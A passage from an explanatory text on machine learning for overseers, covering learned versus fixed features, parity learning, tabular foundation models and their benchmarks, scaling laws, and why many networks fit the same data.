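Experiments like these compare networks with particular kernels, so they can't rule out a better fixed φ. Only a proof that covers every φ can. Earlier proofs of this kind showed a computational advantage for networks, but each assumed a specific distribution of inputs. *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (Feldman, Kamath and Srebro, 2026) asked whether the advantage would disappear if the network had to succeed on every distribution. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, October 2026) proved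 that it can persist.

The theorem is about rules of a simple kind. Take m groups of yes-or-no columns, with m² columns in each group. For each group i, write a list of conditions ψᵢ, such as "column 1 is yes and column 2 is no". The rule is

h(x) = +1 if ψ₁(x) or ψ₂(x) or … or ψₘ(x) holds, and −1 otherwise

A fraud filter has this form if it flags a purchase whenever the location columns match one pattern or the device columns match another. The hypothesis class Hₘ is the set of all rules of this form. With m = 2 there are 8 columns and 6,561 ways to write a rule, and with m = 3 there are 27 columns and about 7.6 trillion ways.

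Barzilai measures the cost of fixed features by dimension complexity, written dc(H). It is the smallest number of features p for which a single φ works for the whole class, so that every rule h in H has some weights w with

h(x) = sign(w · φ(x)) for every input x

The weights may differ from rule to rule, but φ may not. For example, the class of all 16 rules on two yes-or-no columns has dimension complexity 4, and the features 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are enough. For Hₘ, Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, used a result that Razborov and Sherstov published in 2010 to show that the number grows exponentially:

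dc(Hₘ) ≥ 2^(cm), for some constant c > 0

Patel also gave a more efficient way to learn the class, but it used a specialised algorithm rather than training a neural network. Barzilai's learner is a neural network trained in two stages. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each connected to the columns of one group.

The first stage updates the hidden layer once. The program draws a batch of labelled examples and adds random noise to each unit's constant, separately for each example, so that each unit is active on a different part of the batch. It then moves each hidden weight by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or leaves it unchanged if its derivative is zero. By chance, a few units are active only on examples that satisfy the conditions for their group, and the update turns these units into counters.

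Suppose a group has four columns, and its conditions are that column 1 is yes and column 2 is no. A unit is active only on the purchases (yes, no, no, yes) and (yes, no, yes, yes). Three values never occur in these purchases: no in column 1, yes in column 2 and no in column 4. After the step, the unit's output falls by about 1 for each of these values that a new purchase contains. The first two values violate the group's conditions, but the third is absent only by chance in this small sample. A single unit's output cannot separate violations from such coincidences, but a weighted sum of many units with different starting weights can do so for nearly all inputs.

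The second stage finds that sum by freezing the hidden layer and training only the output weights by gradient descent, which is logistic regression on the new features. The bound on a fixed φ does not apply to the network, because its features came from the batch and can differ from one rule or distribution to another.

For any target error ε below 1/4, the network learns every rule in Hₘ under every input distribution, with an expected error of at most ε. If P is the number of parameters and n the number of examples, the computing time is proportional to Pn at most, and

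Pn ≤ exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)))

where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". For large m, an exponent of roughly m^(2/3) is much smaller than one proportional to m. Barzilai also states the gap in terms of a time budget R. For every large enough R, there is a class that the network learns within time R but whose dimension complexity is at least R^(Ω((log R)^(1/3))), where Ω(…) means "at least a constant multiple of". The power of R itself grows with R, so the number of fixed features eventually exceeds R², R¹⁰ and every other fixed power.

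The theorem concerns growth rates and has no direct bearing on tables of realistic size. If all the unstated constants were 1, the bound for the network would fall below the bound for fixed features only when m exceeded 100 million. The designer also gives the network the grouping of the columns, although the bound on fixed features holds even when the designer of φ knows the groups. The training is unusual in that it adds noise. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a report on an AI system for learning theory, states the open question formally for a fully connected network and ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Barzilai answers the broader question about natural forms of gradient-based training, but leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent can achieve a similar gap without the added noise.

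### Parities defeat both

Training does not always find useful features that exist, even though learned features have an advantage on one class of rules. Parities are the standard example. A parity rule picks a subset of the d columns and outputs whether an odd number of them are 1. Exclusive-or is the parity of two columns. With 100 columns there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, and the dimension complexity of the class grows exponentially with d, so a fixed set of features that worked for every parity would be impractically large.

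Gradient training also does badly on parities. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, explain that a network whose size is proportional to d can compute any parity perfectly, but that gradient descent, in the usual mathematical model of it, cannot learn the class in a number of steps polynomial in d. If all inputs are equally common, any two different parities agree on exactly half of them. A network that computes the parity of 19 of the right 20 columns is therefore correct only half the time, and its loss is no lower than if it guessed at random.

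Another kind of algorithm, Gaussian elimination, solves the problem easily if the labels contain no errors. It is the method schools teach for simultaneous equations. Each labelled example gives one equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, about which columns belong to the subset. With 100 columns, slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to find the subset.

The impossibility result has limits. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), such bounds apply most cleanly to gradient descent that follows noisy averages over the whole distribution, whereas ordinary training also uses individual examples. Barzilai notes that researchers have built highly specialised networks that learn parities by imitating Gaussian elimination, but that practical networks are strongly believed to be unable to learn them efficiently. Parities of a few columns can be learned. According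 to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the number of examples needed to learn a parity of k columns out of d grows like d^(k−1). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples for three columns out of 100 and 10¹⁸ for ten.

Therefore, even if a developer can prove that a network is large enough to represent the correct rule, an overseer should not take the proof as evidence that training found that rule.

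### Trees and learned kernels

Many classical machine learning models use fixed features, but some learn theirs. Training a decision tree builds a feature for each group at the end of the tree, such as "balance above $1,500 and not a student". A boosted model is a weighted sum of such features. In Wilson's notation, the splits belong to v, so Barzilai's lower bound does not apply to trees.

Trees still build features in a narrow way. An ordinary split tests one existing column, so no single split can compare two neighbouring pixels or compute a debt-to-income ratio. The greedy search can also miss features that are useful only in combination. On exclusive-or data with equal numbers of all four cases, splitting on either column leaves the impurity at 0.5, so the first split looks useless even though a second split, on the other column, would complete the rule.

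Kernels can adapt too. Wilson objects that claims about what neural networks can do and kernel methods cannot nearly always assume a fixed kernel. Deep kernel learning, which he helped to develop, first passes each input through a neural network g and then applies a similarity function to the results:

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖g(x, v) − g(x′, v)‖²)

Training sets v so that the similarity suits the task. Wilson and his collaborators first demonstrated the method on the face-angle problem.

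A recursive feature machine learns a similarity function without a neural network. It fits an ordinary kernel method f to the n training cases and then calculates how strongly the fitted output responds to changes in each column and combination of columns:

M = (1/n) × Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(xᵢ) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the columns for training case i. The machine then replaces the squared distance between two cases with (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), fits the kernel method again, and repeats. In the table with 98 irrelevant columns, a column that hardly affects the first fit counts for less in the second distance, so the second fit is less sensitive to it, and this continues in later rounds. The final M is a 100 by 100 table that an auditor can read to see which columns most affect the similarity. A deep kernel has no such summary, because its similarity depends on all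 the weights of a network.

For an overseer, whether training changes the features is therefore a more useful question than whether the model is a neural network. Neural networks remain a relatively efficient way to learn features from inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs and text, though Wilson says it is not entirely clear why.

### When changed features are no better

Features can also change a great deal without improving. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, separate the strength of feature learning, which is how far the features move during training, from their quality. They measure quality by comparing a network with its own neural tangent kernel:

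gap = error of the kernel on new cases − error of the network on new cases

A simple staircase function is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each x is a column coded as +1 or −1. The last term alone is a parity, but the earlier terms let a network find the columns one at a time. On staircase functions, the network's lead over the kernel became very large after about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the kernel performed about as well as the network until about 10,000 examples.

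The team then shuffled the labels, so that there was nothing general to learn, and found that most common measures of feature learning could not distinguish this from training on real labels. On CIFAR-10, the features moved about as much with shuffled labels as with real ones. On staircase functions, one measure showed a difference, but the difference disappeared when the team multiplied the network's output by 100, a change that left the error on new cases largely unchanged.

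These networks and benchmarks were small, and the results do not contradict the evidence that learned features often help. But they do mean that a developer cannot show that a network's representation improved in training just by showing how much it changed. To judge whether it improved, an overseer needs results on new cases, ideally alongside those of a model with fixed features.

### Reusing features

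Since v and w are separate, features learned on one task can serve another. A team first trains a network on a large general dataset, which is called pretraining. It then removes the last layer, keeps v, and fits a new w to a small set of examples from its own task. Chatfield and colleagues reused their ImageNet network this way. A team can also continue to train v on the new task, which is called fine-tuning. A pretrained network applied to many tasks is called a foundation model.

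Wilson considers the breadth of these representations relatively distinctive of neural networks. He cites a language model trained to complete text that could forecast numerical time series about as well as models built for that purpose.

Sharing features also means sharing their faults. Suppose pretraining gives two inputs x and x′ identical features, so that φ(x, v) = φ(x′, v). Then

w · φ(x, v) = w · φ(x′, v) for every w

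If v gives two inputs identical features, a new last layer trained on top of the frozen v cannot tell them apart, however many labelled examples it is trained on. If the features are only nearly identical, the new layer needs very large weights to separate them, and these weights also amplify noise.

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their 2012 network to ignore mirror reversal, which makes sense for recognizing leopards because a mirrored leopard is still a leopard. But if another team reused the network's features to tell left-turn signs from right-turn signs, the features might contain little information about which way a sign points. Other teams using the same network could have the same problem, and comparing their systems might not reveal it, because they could all fail on the same signs.

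Designed features can spread a fault in the same way, as SIFT did by ignoring colour. Fine-tuning can add a missing distinction to learned features if the new training data include cases where that distinction matters. A lender that checks its fraud model against a second supplier's model should ask whether both suppliers started from the same pretrained network. If they did, agreement between the models is weaker evidence that either is right.

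## How much data each kind needs, and where each predicts better

A model that learns its features generally needs more data than one that receives good features from a person. Chatfield and colleagues needed only about 5,000 labelled photographs to train a classifier for 20 kinds of object because it used features already learned from 1.2 million other photographs. These data needs affect which kind of model predicts better on a given task and whose data the predictions depend on.

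### The data cost of finding features

Suppose the lender has 100 yes-or-no columns, and customers with a 1 in two particular columns default 4% of the time, against 3% for everyone else. A loan officer who suspects this pair can add the product of the two columns as a feature. This difference becomes statistically significant at the usual 5% level when each group has about 2,600 customers. Without the officer's suspicion, a program has to test all 4,950 pairs, and at the 5% level chance alone would make about 250 useless pairs look useful. Keeping the risk of even one false discovery at 5% requires a stricter threshold, which takes about 13,200 customers in each group to meet.

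Noise creates the same difficulty for a network, even though a network does not run significance tests. With few examples, a hidden unit that fits coincidences in the training table can lower the loss as much as one that detects a real pattern, and it takes more data to tell them apart. A designed feature avoids this search if the designer is right, but a wrong choice can increase the amount of data needed, as with the similarity function that counted 98 irrelevant columns.

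Classical models with few parameters also stop benefiting from extra data early. For a logistic regression with k parameters and n training customers, the expected extra loss from limited data is approximately k/(2n), if the logistic formula suits the data. For the lender's model, which has 4 parameters and 10,000 training customers, this is 0.0002. Data on another million customers would hardly improve its predictions, but adding a more informative variable might.

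A pretrained network has already learned its features from another dataset, so a team needs its own examples only to train the last layer. With 4,096 features and 20 categories, that layer has about 82,000 weights, while the layers before it have tens of millions. How much this reduces the data the team needs depends on how well the pretrained features suit the new task.

### Scaling laws for loss

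For language models, researchers have measured how much more data helps. These networks learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. A common formula for their loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average of −ln(p) on new text, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is from limited data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of text.

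Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI established in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as a power of size and data, and advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger networks. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula above to more than 400 training runs and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from one of the DeepMind team's figures, found that the published constants fitted them poorly, and obtained

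L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

For a network with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.35 = 2.53, which means the network typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−2.53), or 8%. Ten times as much text lowers the last term to 0.15 and the loss to 2.33, which raises the typical probability to 9.7%. A further tenfold increase, to 2 trillion tokens, would lower the loss by only 0.09. More text could not bring this network's loss below 2.18, because the term for its size stays at 0.36.

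The 2022 constants give 2.58 for the same small network, close to the later 2.53, but the two estimates of E differ by 0.13. Two fits can therefore give similar losses within the range of the experiments but different losses far beyond it. The constants also apply to one family of networks and one collection of text, so a developer of a new model has to estimate new ones. The formula predicts average loss, and particular abilities are harder to predict from scale.

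### Why trees beat networks on tables in 2022

Classical methods long did best on business tables, which mix balances, ages and yes-or-no answers and may have only a few thousand rows. Photographs, by contrast, are plentiful, and every number in one measures the same kind of thing. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three methods that combine many decision trees with four kinds of neural network on 45 tabular datasets. In the main comparison, they limited the training set to 10,000 rows. For each method and dataset, they tried about 400 combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust itself, such as the number of trees or the step size. The tree-based methods predicted better however many combinations were tried, and they trained faster.

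To find out why, the team changed the data and tracked the accuracy gap between trees and networks. They first smoothed the training labels, so that cases with similar inputs received similar labels. This made the trees much less accurate but hardly affected the networks, which had evidently not been learning the sharp jumps that the smoothing removed. A tree produces jumps naturally because its prediction changes abruptly at each cut-off.

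Irrelevant columns also contributed to the gap between plain networks and trees. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when the team removed up to half of the columns, starting with the least important, so many columns in a typical table were of little use for prediction. Removing such columns narrowed the gap, and adding columns of random noise widened it.

The last experiment rotated the data, replacing the columns with mixtures of them. For example, if balance and income were on a common scale, the lender could replace them with their sum and their difference. The new columns contain the same information, and a plain network predicts about as well from them because its first layer already computes weighted sums. But a tree tests one column at a time, so it needs many small cuts, alternating between the mixed columns, to approximate a single cut on balance. After random rotations, the networks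 predicted better than the trees.

Being unaffected by rotation is a handicap on ordinary tables, where a column such as age already means something by itself. A plain network has to use data to rediscover the columns that a tree starts with. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a 2004 theorem by Andrew Ng showing that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed by a learning procedure unaffected by rotation grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

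### How a tabular foundation model works

A tabular foundation model is a pretrained network that predicts from tables it has never seen, without any training on them. Most of these models learn from synthetic tables. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a developer's report on one group of such models, and Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, a report on another, describe nearly the same procedure:

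1. A program draws the outline of a table at random, including the numbers of rows and columns, the share of columns that hold categories, and whether the target is a category or a number.
2. It draws a random causal model, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Each variable is a random function of its causes. Some functions are smooth, and others jump like a decision tree.
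3. It generates the rows by computing every variable in order, from causes to effects. It then picks some variables as columns and one as the target, and hides the rest. Neuralk-AI also deletes cells from half of its tables to imitate missing data.
4. It discards tables whose target the columns cannot predict.
5. It splits the remaining rows in two. The network receives the first part with labels and the second part without them, and predicts the missing labels. Gradient descent adjusts the network to lower its loss on those predictions.
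6. The program repeats this with a new table each time.

Cheng and colleagues trained the network for 550,000 steps on batches of 64 tables, or about 35 million tables in all. The lender gives the trained network the labelled rows of past customers and the unlabelled row of an applicant. The network returns a probability of default without changing its parameters. Solving a new task from examples in the input is called in-context learning.

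Training on invented tables can work because it teaches the network to weigh many possible explanations of a table. Let T be the labelled rows and g one way of generating a table. The best possible prediction for a new row x is

p(y | x, T) = Σ p(y | x, g) × p(g | T), summed over every g

Suppose the program generates only two kinds of table, equally often. An applicant has a 10% risk of default under the first kind and a 2% risk under the second. If the lender's rows are four times as probable under the first kind as under the second, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the best prediction is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. Training pushes the network towards this weighted average because the average loss over the synthetic tables is lowest when the network's output equals it. Nobody could calculate the average directly for millions of causal models. The more closely a real table resembles the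 synthetic ones, the better the prediction.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developer's report on a leading model, explains how the network turns a table into a prediction. One stage summarises each column, and a second compresses each row into a single list of numbers. A third compares the new row with the labelled rows. For categories, the output is an average of several sums of the form

p = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

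where y₁ to yₙ are the labels of past customers and the weights α add up to 1. If three customers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first defaulted, p is 0.5. This resembles a kernel method, except that no person chose the similarity function. TabPFN-3 computes the weights with a network of 53 million parameters, and they depend on the whole table.

### TabArena and the lead of the foundation models

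TabArena is a public leaderboard for models that predict from tables. *TabArena* (2025) introduced it with 16 models and with 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. Business and finance supply the most datasets, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). TabArena tests every method on the same random splits into training and test rows, up to 30 per dataset. It can test a method with default hyperparameters, with tuned ones, or as an ensemble that averages several tuned versions. In the first results, networks and foundation models already did as well as boosted trees or better.

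The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as chess does. A model with a 400-point lead should win about 10 out of 11 comparisons. The ratings below come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its September 2026 successor to TabPFN-3. RealMLP is a network trained separately on each table, and the models in the last three rows are boosted trees.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
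| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | not applicable | not applicable |
| RealMLP | 1,217 | 1,401 | 1,474 |
| LightGBM | 1,178 | 1,362 | 1,404 |
| CatBoost | 1,355 | 1,382 | 1,394 |
| XGBoost | 1,203 | 1,329 | 1,352 |

TabPFN-3.5 leads the best tuned trees by 462 points, equivalent to winning about 93% of comparisons. The rankings in the table also depend on the settings. With default hyperparameters, CatBoost is 138 points ahead of RealMLP, but after tuning and ensembling it is 80 points behind.

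Users also don't have to tune the foundation model. TabPFN-3.5 needed about 2 seconds per 1,000 training rows, compared with more than 20 minutes for CatBoost, including tuning. TabPFN-3.5 is slower at prediction, taking 0.44 seconds per 1,000 new rows compared with 0.04 for a single tuned CatBoost model.

Developers have an interest in such results, but other evidence broadly supports them. Neuralk-AI reproduces the official leaderboard of 16 November 2026, on which its own best eligible model ranked fourth of 109 entries, behind competitors including LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular. The top twelve entries all used default settings. In the ETH Zurich study *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) tested eight foundation models on 171 classification datasets. They replaced half of each network's main layers with a single linear function, and the models lost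 almost no accuracy. One of the halved models, Google's TabFM, still beat tuned boosted trees. The advantage over trees therefore does not seem to require the networks' full depth.

An Elo rating counts wins but not their size, so a model that is always slightly better than its rivals can have a large lead in points and make little difference to a lender. TabArena also reports what share of a model's error would be removed by switching to the best method on each dataset. In Prior Labs' figures, this is 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 16.4% for tuned and ensembled LightGBM, so TabPFN-3.5 is ahead, but by less than a 93% win rate suggests. This measure exaggerates tiny differences, though, on datasets that every good model almost solves.

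### Grouped and large tables

Whether a random split is a fair test depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people with the same table of card transactions. One wants to find past frauds for an investigation, so a random sample of past transactions is a fair test. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, so the test transactions need to be later than all the training data. A third kind of split keeps related rows together, so the test contains only groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country.

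The same team built BeyondArena to include all three. Its 142 datasets, selected from 1,128, have between 100 and 1 million training rows. The team compared 11 models. They tuned the trees and conventional networks over 25 random hyperparameter combinations and ensembled them, while the three foundation models ran without tuning. The foundation models led on small tables and random splits. On 70% of the datasets, at least one foundation model matched or beat every conventional model. But tuned trees and networks led on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows.

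Dataset size explained most of the foundation models' apparent weakness on splits by time and on tables with many columns. For example, 57% of the datasets split by time had more than 100,000 rows, against 8% of the others. When the team allowed for such overlaps, only size and grouping still made a significant difference. Two of the three foundation models could not run on the largest tables, so the team gave them the scores of a default random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. But two models that did run on all the largest tables also fell far behind on them. Several members of the team work for Prior Labs or helped to create the foundation models under test, so the unfavourable findings went against their interest.

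TabPFN-3.5 narrowed the gap within a few months. Prior Labs changed its generator to produce more realistic grouped tables and doubled the width of the network's final stage. In Prior Labs' report, the new model ranks first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned and ensembled networks still lead on grouped, time-split and large data, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on grouped and time-split tables of up to 100,000 rows.

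TabPFN-3.5's first place on grouped data depends on a change to the test. BeyondArena's standard procedure removes the column that identifies the group, such as the hospital's number, from datasets where labels vary within a group. Prior Labs gave that column to its own models, which raised TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place, with a rating of 1,240, to first, with 1,288, on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs argues that this is fairer because tuned models already benefit from group information during tuning. It also tried the column on other models, but only in their default form, and concedes that tuned versions might have gained from it too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that TabPFN-3.5 would beat a tuned competitor that also received the column.

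By October 2026, foundation models led BeyondArena overall. They hold the first eleven of 41 places, all with default settings, in the leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues reproduce. The best conventional network, a tuned and ensembled RealMLP, is twelfth, and LightGBM is nineteenth. Of the 142 datasets, 103 use random splits, so the overall ranking is weak evidence of how models perform on grouped or very large tables.

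### A three-way split on 1,815 datasets

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a more even split in *OmniTabBench*. They collected 3,030 datasets and used a language model to sort and screen them. TabPFN-v2, an older model, could handle 1,815 of the datasets. Boosted trees scored best on 31.6% of those, conventional networks on 33.9% and TabPFN-v2 on 34.5%.

The design explains much of the difference from the leaderboards:

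| Benchmark | Datasets | Training rows | Test rows | Settings of trees and conventional networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 comparison | 45 | up to 10,000 | random | tuned, about 400 combinations |
| TabArena | 51 | 500 to 100,000 | random, many splits | default, tuned, and ensembled |
| BeyondArena | 142 | 100 to 1 million | random, later, or from new groups | default, tuned over 25 combinations, and ensembled |
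| OmniTabBench | 1,815 | up to about 10,000 | random, one split | default |

Jiang and colleagues credited each family with the best test score among its members, which favored trees and networks because they tested several of each but only one foundation model, TabPFN-v2. If all eight models had been equally good, TabPFN-v2 would have won about one dataset in eight, so winning 34.5% is a strong result. It also had the best average rank. The data were split only once, so some of the narrow wins are luck. The trees and networks also ran untuned, which disadvantaged them, especially networks such as RealMLP.

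TabPFN-v2 did best on the smallest tables, which averaged about 2,800 rows. Networks did best on larger tables, which averaged about 8,300 rows and had more columns that hold categories. Trees did best where the columns had more lopsided distributions, which fits the 2022 finding that they handle irregular data well. These are averages and the groups overlap a lot, so a rule based on them cannot replace a test on the table in question. The study also does not cover the models of late 2026, which are much stronger than TabPFN-v2.

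### Choosing a model for one task

The best method varies between datasets, so an overseer should not accept an opaque model just because it ranks high on a leaderboard. Leaderboards also rarely show what the overseer most needs to know, which is how much accuracy would be lost by using a readable model. For example, Grinsztajn and colleagues left out every dataset on which logistic regression, or linear regression for numerical targets, came within 5% of both a network and boosted trees. That makes sense for comparing strong methods, but it removes the tasks where a simple model is good enough.

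The lender can answer the question only by testing the candidates on its own customers. It should tune each model with similar effort and choose enough test cases that match the intended use, such as later applicants or those from a new region. Suppose 5,000 test customers include 150 defaulters, and each model rejects the same number of applicants. A foundation model catches 96 of the defaulters and the four-coefficient logistic regression catches 90, including 80 that both catch. The models then differ on only 26 defaulters, 16 caught only by the foundation model and 10 only by the regression. Tossing 26 coins gives a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The lender would have no good reason, on this evidence, to give up a formula that anyone can check, though a larger test might provide one.

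Average accuracy can also hide specific failures. Neuralk-AI tested ten foundation models on synthetic tables of 2,000 rows where the label was the parity of eight yes-or-no columns, with 5% of the labels flipped. Eight such columns have only 256 combinations, so each occurs about eight times. A lookup table would therefore get most cases right. Three of the models, including two of Neuralk-AI's own, reached the best possible accuracy of about 95%, and TabFM came close. The other six scored between 51% and 67%. One of them was Kumo-Tabular, which led BeyondArena's random-split ranking. Neuralk-AI designed the test itself, and real tables seldom contain parities, but the results show that a high-ranking model can still fail to learn a simple rule.

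With a pretrained model, each prediction also depends on the millions of tables used to train the network, which the lender cannot inspect. The lender can inspect the records of past customers that it supplies, and Cheng and colleagues warn that wrong labels among them can silently degrade the output. Even synthetic training tables contain assumptions that may not hold for the lender's customers. Cheng and colleagues also note that discarding tables with unpredictable targets may make a model worse on real data with weak signals. Loan defaults may well be such data, since much of what causes them, such as illness or job loss, is not in the table.

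According to Neuralk-AI, some developers also pretrain on real tables, which creates a risk that benchmark datasets end up in the training data. Others use real tables to guide development. In one comparison, Prior Labs followed an earlier protocol that leaves out 26 datasets because developers had used them while building TabPFN-v2 and a rival model. A developer that repeatedly adjusts its generator and checks the result on the same public datasets can fit the benchmark without training on it. Testing on fresh data from the user's own task avoids this problem.

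People can check a model only as far as they have access to it. Prior Labs publishes the weights of TabPFN-3.5 but does not disclose how its most accurate version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, works. The licence for the published weights permits internal evaluation but not commercial use, which it defines to include benchmarking for procurement decisions. A lender that wants to compare the model with its logistic regression before buying should first agree on the terms of the test with Prior Labs.

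## Why many different models fit the same data

The lender's foundation model and its logistic regression identified almost the same number of defaulters in the test but differed on 26 of them. A developer who trains one network twice on the same table can also get two models that differ in this way. An overseer therefore needs to know how much of a model's behaviour comes from the data and how much from chance during training.

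### One optimum or many

A smooth loss L is convex if, for any two parameter settings u and w, the loss halfway between them is no higher than the average of the losses at the two ends:

L(½u + ½w) ≤ ½L(u) + ½L(w)

Logistic regression has a convex loss, because the loss on each customer is a convex function of the sum z, and z is linear in the coefficients. Practitioners usually add a penalty such as λ(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²) to keep the coefficients small, which is one form of regularization. The penalty also guarantees a single best setting, because if two different settings tied for the lowest total of loss and penalty, the setting halfway between them would have an even lower total.

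Without the penalty, different coefficients can fit the data equally well. Suppose the table lists balance twice by mistake. Coefficients of 1 and 0 on the two columns give the same predictions as 0 and 1, or as ½ and ½. The squared coefficients add up to 1 in the first two cases and to 0.5 in the third, so the penalty selects the even split.

An auditor who has the table and λ can fit the model with any reliable software, from any starting point, and get the lender's coefficients up to rounding. The auditor can even check them without repeating the fit. At the optimum, every feature j satisfies

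(1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢⱼ + 2λbⱼ = 0

where xᵢⱼ is customer i's value for the feature, pᵢ is the predicted probability of default and yᵢ is the label. The constant b₀ satisfies the same equation with xᵢⱼ = 1 and no penalty term. No other coefficients satisfy all these equations. Support vector machines have convex training problems too.

A neural network's loss is generally not convex. The two networks that computed exclusive-or earlier, h₁ − 2h₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), both have a loss of zero. Averaging their weights gives

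output = ReLU(x₁) − 0.5 × ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

This network outputs −0.25 instead of 1 for a customer who lives at home and buys abroad, and 0.75 instead of 0 for one who lives and buys abroad. The loss is therefore positive halfway between two settings where it is zero, which would be impossible if the loss were convex. Its derivatives are zero at many different settings, so an auditor who finds that they are zero learns little about whether another run would have given the same network.

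Several arbitrary factors affect which model training produces. The random seed, a number that starts the program's random choices, fixes the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. That order matters because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. Hardware matters because computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between devices and sometimes between runs, and the differences can grow over thousands of training steps. An auditor may need the seed, the data order, the software versions and the same type of processor to reproduce a network exactly, but recomputing a finished network's outputs is much easier.

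A small experiment illustrates how many solutions can fit the same data. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on rules with seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations. They used 64 combinations for training. The other 64 could have any labels, so 2⁶⁴ rules, about 18 billion billion, fit the training data perfectly. From 1,000 random starts, the networks learned many different rules from this set.

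Wilson describes a finding called mode connectivity: researchers can usually join two separately trained large networks by a simple curve of parameter settings along which the training loss stays close to zero. The networks along the curve make different predictions on new cases, so they are different models rather than one model written in different ways.

### Networks that memorize random labels

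Most of the 2⁶⁴ rules that fit the 64 training cases are useless on the other 64. For each remaining input, half of these rules answer yes and half answer no, so a rule picked at random would do no better than guessing. It is therefore surprising that networks large enough to memorize their training data predict well on new cases.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether real networks have that much room. They took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, replaced every label with one chosen at random from the ten categories, and trained standard networks without changing their settings. Nothing in the photographs could predict these labels, so a network could fit them only by memorizing. The table gives results without regularization. With the true labels, all four networks also fitted the training set perfectly.

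| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

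Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels assigned to more than a million photographs, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 categories.

The team also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct cases with d features. The lender's table of 10,000 customers and three features would need 20,003. The proof uses d weights to combine the features into one number that differs for every customer, then sorts the customers by that number. Each customer gets a hidden unit that becomes active just below that customer's number. The first customer activates only the first unit, so that unit's output weight can be set to give the right label. The second customer activates the first two units, so the second output weight can be set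 to correct any remaining error. The same step is repeated for each later customer.

Regularization does not explain why networks in ordinary use don't just memorize their training data. Random crops and a penalty on the weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to only 89.05%. Regularization mattered more on ImageNet, where all the methods together raised accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%. But 59.8% is still far above chance, and the ImageNet network reproduced 91% of the random training labels even with dropout and a weight penalty.

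### Why the classical bounds give no guarantee

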